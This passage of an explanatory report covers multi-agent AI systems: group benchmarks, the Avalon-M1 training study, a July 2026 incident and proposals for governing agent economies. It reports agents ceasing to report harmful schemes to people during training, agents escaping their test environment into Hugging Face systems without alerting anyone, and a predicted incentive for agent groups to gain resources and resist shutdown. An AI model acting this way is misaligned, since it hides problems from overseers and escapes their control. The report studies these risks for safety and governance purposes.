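| Professional tasks (JobBench) | 21.4% | 30.3% | 34.2% | 37.0% |
| Advanced mathematical proofs | 23.8% | 43.7% | 45.2% | 39.0% |
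| Hard software repairs (SWE-Bench Pro) | 27.5% | 35.3% | 29.4% | 23.5% |
| Command-line work (Terminal-Bench) | 48.3% | 46.1% | 47.2% | 41.6% |

Professional tasks divide easily, so each additional agent helped. Changes to one program tend to depend on each other, and on that work eight specialist agents did worse than one agent.

A group also writes far more text than one agent, which alone could explain its advantage. When Zarov and colleagues had a single agent work until it had written as much as the group of eight specialists, it achieved about four-fifths of the group's gain. Eight agents that never communicated scored about as well as the group on average when a ninth run chose the best of their answers. The group had a clearer advantage in speed, taking about a third as long as the single agent and a little over half as long as the independent agents.

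Training also mattered. Another model built on the same base saw its score fall by an average of 2.7 points when it worked in the same kind of group, though this may just have been because it was unfamiliar with the software.

Coordination takes up a larger share of working time as groups grow, rising from 12% with one specialist to 30% with eight. Tyson (2026) reports in *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’* that teams of 50 agents failed after sinking into "paralyzing bureaucracy".

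### Refusing to do harm, but no longer reporting it

Zarov and colleagues ran three simulated emergencies at ten points during Avalon-M1's training, with 30 runs each time. They recorded whether agents took part in something harmful and whether they told a person about it:

| Scenario | Harmful action | Reported early in training | Reported at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents could take control from a human committee | Never taken | 100% of runs | At most 7% of runs |
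| A company wants engineers to sign a doctored safety report | At least 99% of agents refused | 68% of agents | 53% of agents |
| Other agents propose a cyberattack | Nobody joined | 77% of runs | 0% of runs |

The fall in the doctored-report case may be due to chance, because reporting dropped to 36% partway through and then recovered. In the other two cases the decline lasted. Most of the agents still discussed the problem in their written reasoning. Zarov and colleagues call the pattern "organisational insularity". They suspect it arose because training rewarded results inside the group and never rewarded a report to anyone outside it, but they did not test this.

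The collective reward made the model more cooperative in one setting and less in another. The share of groups in which a specialist planned or offered to help a teammate rose from 10% towards 60%. In a separate game, eight agents each chose between a small guaranteed payment and a larger one that depended on at least six of them cooperating. The share willing to cooperate fell from 98% to 56%. The agents' reasoning became more cautious about relying on others, but not more selfish.

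Zarov and colleagues also worry about what a more capable model might learn from this kind of training. If larger groups score better, a group has a reason to acquire more agents and computing power than its operators gave it. Long tasks could similarly favour groups that are hard to shut down. This is a prediction, and no agent in the tests seized control. Avalon-M1's software also blocked any attempt to exceed the hiring limit. The results above suggest that the incentive to grow would be weaker for some kinds of work, since a group that did best with two specialists would gain nothing from a thousand. The incentive would remain for work that divides as easily as the professional tasks.

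### Teams that a person directs

The most impressive results from large groups have come from teams with people in charge. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* describes how dozens of agents working under one researcher wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Anthropic published the proof in September 2026. Mathematicians had known a proof since the 1990s, so the researcher could set a fixed goal. A computer could also check every step however the agents had divided the work, which would not be possible for a goal like a thriving settlement in Minecraft.

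People can direct a large group of agents without managing each one. OpenAI used groups of agents to solve a problem about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. According to Zarov and colleagues, the group that produced the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once, and they could message one another. Researchers chose which version of the problem each group attempted, moved agents between problems and passed insights from one group to another. OpenAI did not try the problem with a single agent, so the result doesn't show how much using a group helped.

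Agents in a directed team can also form some structure themselves. Zarov and colleagues cite an Anthropic test in which 100 agents received only messaging tools. When they had to write computer-checked proofs, about a dozen became deputies between the lead agent and the rest. On a different task, agents running the same model kept a flat structure. How a group organises itself therefore depends partly on the task, and a person can leave that to the agents while still deciding the work's purpose and when it stops.

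### The July 2026 event and what people made of it

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents separately, but they found one another, shared ideas and formed teams. Abrahamsson and colleagues report that METR counted about 1,200 agents on a message board the agents had set up. The agents left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and none of them alerted a person.

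Michael Morris, who studies how human groups form norms and trust, thinks "tribe" describes these agents better than "swarm". A swarm, such as a flock of birds, forms when each member reacts to its neighbours. A tribe also has shared rules, members who make sacrifices for the group and institutions that outlast any one of them. Morris (2026), in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, finds all three in the agents' logs. The agents agreed on commands such as HOLD and VETO, created identity badges after impostors appeared, and discussed spending their own computing budgets on experiments that would benefit only others.

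These details show that the agents did more than copy their neighbours. They are weaker evidence for Morris's further suggestion that the agents were becoming conscious of themselves as a community. The models may have been drawing on human writing, as with the Moltbook posts about self-preservation, and a badge is a practical defence against impostors whether or not the agents feel any loyalty. Morris says a few compromised members can lead a whole swarm astray, as the stubborn agents did in the naming game. A testable prediction is that a group that checks identities and can veto a plan will be harder to mislead than a swarm, and also harder for its operators to disrupt.

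In *AI: the swarm is here*, Andrea Baronchelli, one of the researchers behind the naming-game experiments, argues that the agents were still pursuing the goal OpenAI had set them. He rejects any talk of awakening and says they needed no hatred, desire for freedom or master plan. A shared memory let all the agents use what any one of them discovered. He also warns against generalising too far, because OpenAI had reduced the models' usual refusals for the test.

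Tom Davenport, another commentator, wants large swarms outlawed. A limit on numbers would be easier to state than a rule about behaviour, and it would address the fear that groups gain abilities as they grow. It would also have prohibited the team that worked on Navier-Stokes, unless the law exempted directed teams. It might not have covered the July event, because OpenAI had started its agents as separate tests and did not intend to run a swarm. To prevent a repeat, the law would also have to govern what separate agents can share.

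Bariach and Law (2026) similarly argue in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* that safety will depend on the world agents share. Separate storage and access logs would be a start, but they may not be enough, because when OpenAI removed the agents' first message board, the agents made another.

Baronchelli concludes that researchers need to study populations of agents in their own right. Ten agents may be redundant and an eleventh may make a useful division of labour possible, while a hundred may swamp their shared channels with messages. Avalon-M1 provides some measurements of this kind, but only for groups of up to nine. Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) also argue in *Emergence World* that tests lasting minutes or hours miss slow changes in behaviour, and they have built a shared world in which agents can run continuously. OpenAI could at least observe and stop every agent involved in July,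 because it owned them all. Groups of agents with different owners would need rules that all the owners accept.

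## A proposal for a governed agent economy

Researchers at Google DeepMind outlined such rules in September 2025, before Muse, Moltbook or the July event. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) uses the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade with one another. The researchers report no experiments, but draw on economics, law and computer science to argue that people should design these markets deliberately instead of letting them develop on their own.

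### By accident or by design, open or sealed

Tomašev and colleagues describe agent economies along two dimensions. The first is origin, or whether people build the economy on purpose or it grows by accident as companies and individuals put agents to work. The second is permeability, or how far events in the agent economy can affect the human economy, and vice versa. Permeability is a matter of degree, because an agent economy with no connection to the outside would be of little use.

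Markets described earlier can fill all four combinations:

| | Open to the human economy | Mostly sealed off |
|---|---|---|
| **Arose by accident** | Muse and other agents buying from ordinary shops | Moltbook agents offering one another work for tokens |
| **Designed** | Project Deal, where agents sold employees' real belongings | Microsoft's simulated restaurant market, where no real money moved |

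The Moltbook example fits least well. Nobody planned the job adverts, and gains and losses stay inside the agent economy as long as its token buys nothing elsewhere. But once anyone starts exchanging the token for dollars, they can spread to the wider economy.

### Why the default is accidental and open

An agent economy can form without anyone deciding to create one. One company gives its assistant a payment tool, another uses an agent to handle sales, and standards such as MCP and A2A let the two agents deal with each other. Owners want agents that can obtain real things, such as a hotel room or a spare part, so each useful connection ties the agent economy a little more closely to the human one.

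Once the border between the agent economy and the wider economy is open, it is hard to close again. Tomašev and colleagues argue that permeability is a collective property that no single actor controls. A bank that refuses transfers ordered by agents may lose customers immediately, but it does little to protect the wider economy unless other banks refuse too. Each bank therefore has a reason to keep accepting these transfers, even if all of them would prefer a tighter border. Without an agreement, the result is a highly permeable economy that nobody designed.

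Events since 2025 mostly fit this argument. In the week of Black Friday, most of the agent orders Forter recorded went through shops' ordinary web pages, which agents could use without anyone building a market for them. Agents still place very few orders, so the "vast" economy the paper expects is a long way off. Some companies also control more of the border than the argument suggests. Amazon blocks outside agents from a large part of American online shopping. The drug company MSD has taken a similar approach to its own data. By default, it confines the agents in its suppliers' software to those suppliers' platforms, according to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority.

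### How a shock crosses the border

On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, as Baronchelli (2026) recounts in *Who governs the swarm?* Tomašev and colleagues use this "flash crash" as a warning, because automated traders were reacting to one another faster than people could follow. A joint report by two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, traced it through roughly these steps:

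1. A fund manager's program began selling $4.1 billion of futures, contracts whose value follows an index of large companies' shares. The program matched its pace to the amount of trading in the previous minute and ignored the price.
2. High-frequency traders' software bought the contracts and quickly resold them, largely to one another. In one 14-second stretch it traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to its holdings. All this trading made the market look busy, so the selling program sped up.
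3. As futures fell, other traders bought them cheaply and sold the matching shares. This carried the fall from the futures market into the share market.
4. The futures exchange paused trading for five seconds, and futures prices began to recover.
5. Many firms' share-trading systems had meanwhile stopped because prices were moving so fast. With few buyers left, some shares briefly sold for a cent.

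The fall spread because some traders worked in both markets. In an agent economy, anyone who can exchange agents' money for ordinary money could spread losses in the same way. Suppose agents pay one another in credits, and the credits lose half their value overnight. A repair firm that keeps 2% of its cash in credits loses 1% of its cash. If it keeps 60% in credits, it loses 30% and may not be able to pay its staff. The danger grows with the share of business that passes through the agents' markets, even if the border between the two economies stays the same.

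Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving agents their own currency and controlling its exchange for ordinary money. If each owner could convert only £50 a day, a crash in the agent economy would spread to shops slowly, and people would have time to respond. But the limit would also make agents less useful. The student's agent would need four days to convert enough for a £170 bicycle.

Exchange limits would do little about harms that arrive gradually. Pricing agents can settle on high prices without causing the sudden movement that would trigger a pause. A company can also replace its bookkeepers with agents without using any agent currency, so the limits would not apply. Tomašev and colleagues call the loss of human jobs perhaps the most significant challenge of a permeable economy, and they recommend retraining and stronger unemployment support.

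### Auctions with equal budgets

Stronger agents got better prices in Project Deal, but the difference hardly matters over five purchases. Tomašev and colleagues expect agents to negotiate far more often than people do, which would let small advantages add up.

The proposed remedy adapts an idea from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Everyone receives the same amount of an agent currency, and their agents bid for shared resources such as computing power, data or a place near the front of a queue. By Dworkin's "envy test", the outcome is fair if nobody would prefer another person's purchases and leftover currency to their own.

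Suppose Maya and Leo each start with 100 credits, and an unspent credit is worth 1 to its owner. Their agents bid for two lots:

| | Computing time | Dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Worth to Maya | 90 | 40 |
| Worth to Leo | 60 | 50 |

The price of each lot rises until one agent drops out. Leo's agent drops out of the bidding for the computing time at 60 credits, and Maya's drops out of the bidding for the dataset at 40. Maya ends up with the computing time and 40 credits, and Leo with the dataset and 60 credits. Maya values her own result at 130 and Leo's at 100. Leo values his own at 110 and Maya's at 100. Neither would swap, so the auction passes the test.

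Equal budgets do not make the agents equal, however, as Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge. If Leo's agent wrongly believes that the dataset is worth only 30 to him, Maya's agent wins both lots for 90 credits. Leo keeps his 100 credits but has reason to envy Maya, because he would value her two lots and 10 leftover credits at 120.

A defender of the auction can answer that it at least limits the harm. Maya's agent can never spend more than 100 credits, whereas in an ordinary market a rich owner with a good agent benefits from both the money and the agent. The rules can also make clever strategy less useful. In this auction, an agent generally does best by bidding up to what a lot is worth to its owner. But the agent still has to know what its owner wants, as in Project Swap, and Leo lost out because his agent didn't.

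The auction also does not help people who have no agent. They may be at a disadvantage elsewhere too. Baronchelli cites an experiment by Laurito and colleagues in which language models chose between comparable products and between academic papers, and tended to favour those that a language model had described.

Equal budgets would also tempt people to pose as several people. The average Moltbook owner, with 88 registered agents, would have collected 8,800 credits if every agent had received 100. The organisers would have to give budgets to people, not agents, and check that each person claims only once. Tomašev and colleagues mention two such checks. BrightID relies on a person's connections to people it has already verified, and Worldcoin turns a scan of the iris into a code. Either check would exclude some people, such as newcomers without connections or those who refuse a scan.

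### Markets organised around a public mission

Tomašev and colleagues describe a "mission economy", in which a public body would choose a goal and reward agents for contributing to it, whereas an ordinary market rewards them for serving whoever pays. The idea comes from the economist Mariana Mazzucato, who argues that governments should shape markets around major social problems. The paper recommends starting with small trials, such as managing a university's electricity, a city's delivery vehicles or a farming district's water.

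At the university, each building's agent might offer to use less electricity at busy hours, for example by delaying car charging. A central market would buy the cheapest reductions that together met the target. If the library's agent had relied on a forecasting agent, part of its payment would go to that agent and part to whoever supplied the weather data. Tomašev and colleagues expect such payments to encourage agents to specialise in what they do well.

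In the simulated town in Nepal, no agent was responsible for total wages. A mission market could help in economies like this one by giving agents a reason to improve such totals.

But agents could earn the rewards without serving the purpose. If the university pays for reductions below a building's usual demand, an agent can waste electricity the week before to make the usual demand look higher. If the market rewards only electricity savings, agents might also let lecture rooms overheat. Kirchherr and colleagues, whom the paper cites, criticise mission policies more broadly for oversimplified goals, too much trust in central planners, consultation with too few people, favouritism towards chosen industries and harm to other goals.

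Tomašev and colleagues reply that a narrow mission is easier to specify than everything people value, and that its organisers can adjust the rewards quickly when agents exploit them. They also want missions to reward outcomes without prescribing the method. This is convincing for electricity, because a meter measures the whole university's use and a small trial limits the harm from mistakes. It is less convincing for a mission such as improving public health, where people disagree about what would count as success. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that mission policies have yet to produce results in many areas.

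To avoid the decline in reports of wrongdoing seen in Avalon-M1's training, a mission market might have to pay for such reports as well as for results.

### Credentials that follow an agent

Bidders and sellers also need to know whom they are dealing with. A2A's signed agent cards can already prove who issued a card. Tomašev and colleagues would add a record of what the agent has done. In the sale of a used bicycle, it could work like this:

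1. The seller's agent has a permanent identifier, linked to a public file that contains the key for checking its signatures.
2. After each successful sale, the marketplace signs a digital certificate, called a verifiable credential, and the agent stores it.
3. The student's agent asks for these credentials and checks the marketplace's signature. They are useful only if she trusts the marketplace.
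4. If the seller's agent cheats, the marketplace or a regulator can cancel its credentials.

Another credential could name the person or company responsible for the agent. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) likewise wants each agent to have its own identifier, tied to the identity of the user or system that operates the agent.

An agent can name its owner without revealing everything about them. A zero-knowledge proof lets the agent prove a statement without disclosing the facts behind it. In Project Deal, for example, Rowan's agent could have used one to show that it could afford a $65 bicycle without disclosing its $100 limit.

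A dishonest agent could still discard a bad reputation by taking a new identifier, which costs almost nothing. A good reputation can also mislead, because the owner may have switched the agent to a cheaper model after earning it. The best answer is to attach the reputation record to the owner as well as the agent, and to treat newcomers cautiously, for example by requiring a deposit or allowing only small sales. Tomašev and colleagues mention that governments could go further and outlaw trade with unregistered agents.

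That would work on owners who want to stay in business, but some agents may have no owner to hold responsible. Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose* recounts meetings with people, some well-resourced, who intend to release swarms of self-sustaining agents. Other agents could refuse to deal with them, but an unregistered agent that offers a discount would always find some customers. Credentials can also establish who did something without preventing a bad collective outcome. For example, two pricing agents with spotless records could still keep prices high.

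### Who enforces the rules

Bariach and Law use a story about fishing boats to explain why good behaviour by individual agents may not last. A radio message warns a hundred boats of whales, and ninety turn back. The other ten return with a full catch, so fewer captains will heed the next warning. Similarly, an agent that respects a limit may lose business to one that ignores it. Bariach and Law still want developers to train safe models, but they argue for investing just as seriously in the conditions and incentives that agents share.

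Some arithmetic shows what those incentives require. If ignoring the warning earns a boat £2,000 and patrols catch one offender in five, the fine has to exceed £10,000 before turning back pays better. If an offender can change its name and escape the fine, no amount is enough. Bariach and Law's argument therefore depends on something like Tomašev's credentials. It also offers a way to restrain swarms without outlawing large ones, as Davenport (2026) proposes in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*

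Enforcement also has to be fast. Tomašev and colleagues propose three levels of oversight. Automated monitors would watch the market and flag suspicious activity. Other automated systems could then freeze a payment or an account while they gathered evidence. Human experts would decide only the hardest or most serious cases. The experts could use counts of published tools, like Stein's, to anticipate new kinds of agent. Monitors that ran on the same few models as the traders might share their blind spots, so the operators would need to consider this when choosing monitors.

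The speed of each level doesn't determine who controls it. If Amazon ran all three on its own site, it could write the rules, freeze a competitor's agent and then hear the appeal. Baronchelli thinks a few platforms will probably each govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between platforms. He starts from the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's view that a person who authorises a representative is bound by what the representative agrees to. This fits a single bargain between two agents. But when thousands of bargains produce a going price or a standard contract, nobody has authorised the result, even though everyone has to trade on those terms.

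Baronchelli prefers to give different institutions different powers, as financial markets do, rather than rely on a single sovereign, which was Hobbes's solution to disorder. A stock exchange can halt trading, a regulator can investigate the exchange, and a court can overrule the regulator. He judges any such arrangement by whether a person harmed by an outcome that many agents produced can reach "someone with the authority to put it right".

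When power is divided among institutions, they can be slow to act, and each may leave a problem to the others. The response to the flash crash suggests a way to manage the delay. The exchange automatically paused trading for five seconds, and the regulators investigated afterwards. An agent market could likewise let its operator freeze a payment for an hour but require an independent body to approve anything longer.

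### What official rules say about agents in 2026

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the most extensive binding law on AI, but it does not treat agents as a separate category. It covers them because it broadly defines an AI system as one that operates with some autonomy and whose output can influence physical or virtual surroundings. Its obligations fall on the companies that develop or use a system and depend heavily on the system's purpose. An agent that screens job applicants generally counts as high-risk, while one that buys bicycles does not. The Act therefore regulates agents one system at a time and does little to address harm caused by a combination of systems that each comply.

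Singapore's government launched a framework specifically for agents in January 2026 and expanded it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) recommends that every agent have a unique identity tied to a supervising agent, a person or a department, and that no agent have more access than the person who authorised it. It also recommends that companies keep a central list of their agents, require human approval for irreversible actions such as payments, and, where possible, enforce limits in software instead of relying on instructions to the model.

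The framework illustrates this advice with Dayos, a software firm that uses an agent for internal IT requests. The agent resolves 60% of requests, including password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, it suggests a repair that an engineer must approve. It does not handle the remaining 10%, such as security changes.

The May version added risks from groups of agents, which it categorises as miscoordination, conflict and collusion. In one example, pricing agents at different organisations observe each other's prices and converge on higher ones. But the advice is for organisations that deploy agents, and each can control only its own. IMDA acknowledges that outcomes become harder to test and anticipate when agents cross organisational boundaries. Compliance is voluntary, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI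 Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, although organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

American standards are at an earlier stage. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes an initiative on agents that NIST began in early 2026, covering industry standards, open protocols, and research on security and identity. That February, NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) still asked companies how they might identify agents at all. By late October, NIST had general principles, which Booth (2026) presents in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. NIST cannot punish companies that ignore its standards. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is also voluntary. Its advice, such as restricting how agents communicate, is mainly for organisations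 that train or test highly capable agents.

Officials have therefore taken identity further than the other remedies that Tomašev and colleagues propose. This is understandable, since a company can register its own agents without waiting for others, while a market operator or a government would have to create equal budgets and public missions.

### Who answers when many agents cause the harm

When an agent causes harm, the first step is to find out what went wrong. Tomašev and colleagues list seven possible causes, six of which point to a responsible party. A faulty model points to its developer, and faulty software around the model points to whoever built the agent. Bad input data or a malicious request points to the user. Hacking by another agent points to the attacker, who may be impossible to find, and failed safeguards point to whoever ran them. The seventh cause is a problem that arises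 from the interaction of agents, and there may be no individual at fault.

The bank run described earlier is one such case, because each transfer is lawful and would be harmless by itself. Complete records would show who moved what and when, but not that any depositor did something wrong. Competition law has a similar gap, because it mainly covers sellers who agreed on a price.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will help some victims. It covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the whole amount from any one of them, and the companies then divide the cost among themselves. But the victim still has to show that a product was defective. The directive covers injuries, damaged property and destroyed data, but not purely financial losses, such as paying too much for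 a bicycle.

Tomašev and colleagues recommend that the law treat a coordinated system of agents as a single responsible entity, much as it treats a company. This approach suits agents that work together on a plan, like Avalon-M1's chief executive and its specialists. Victims would not have to work out which agent made the decisive mistake. The comparison with a company is weaker for agents that belong to strangers. A company has money of its own, and directors who can change what it does. The depositors' agents in a bank run have neither, and may never have exchanged a message. Even if the law treated them as one entity, somebody would have to decide how much each depositor owed for a collapse that none of them could have foreseen.

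Small losses are also hard to recover in practice. If pricing agents make 1,000 students overpay by £5 each, the total harm is £5,000, but no student will go to court over £5. A regulator or a group lawsuit could combine the claims, but would still need a defendant.

The marketplace operator is the most promising party to hold responsible, because it can see all the trades, pause them and change the rules. A law could require it to monitor for such patterns and compensate users if it ignored them. Its size would also make it easier to find and sue than a thousand separate sellers. But two agents can also find each other through their agent cards and trade directly over A2A, in which case there is no marketplace operator.
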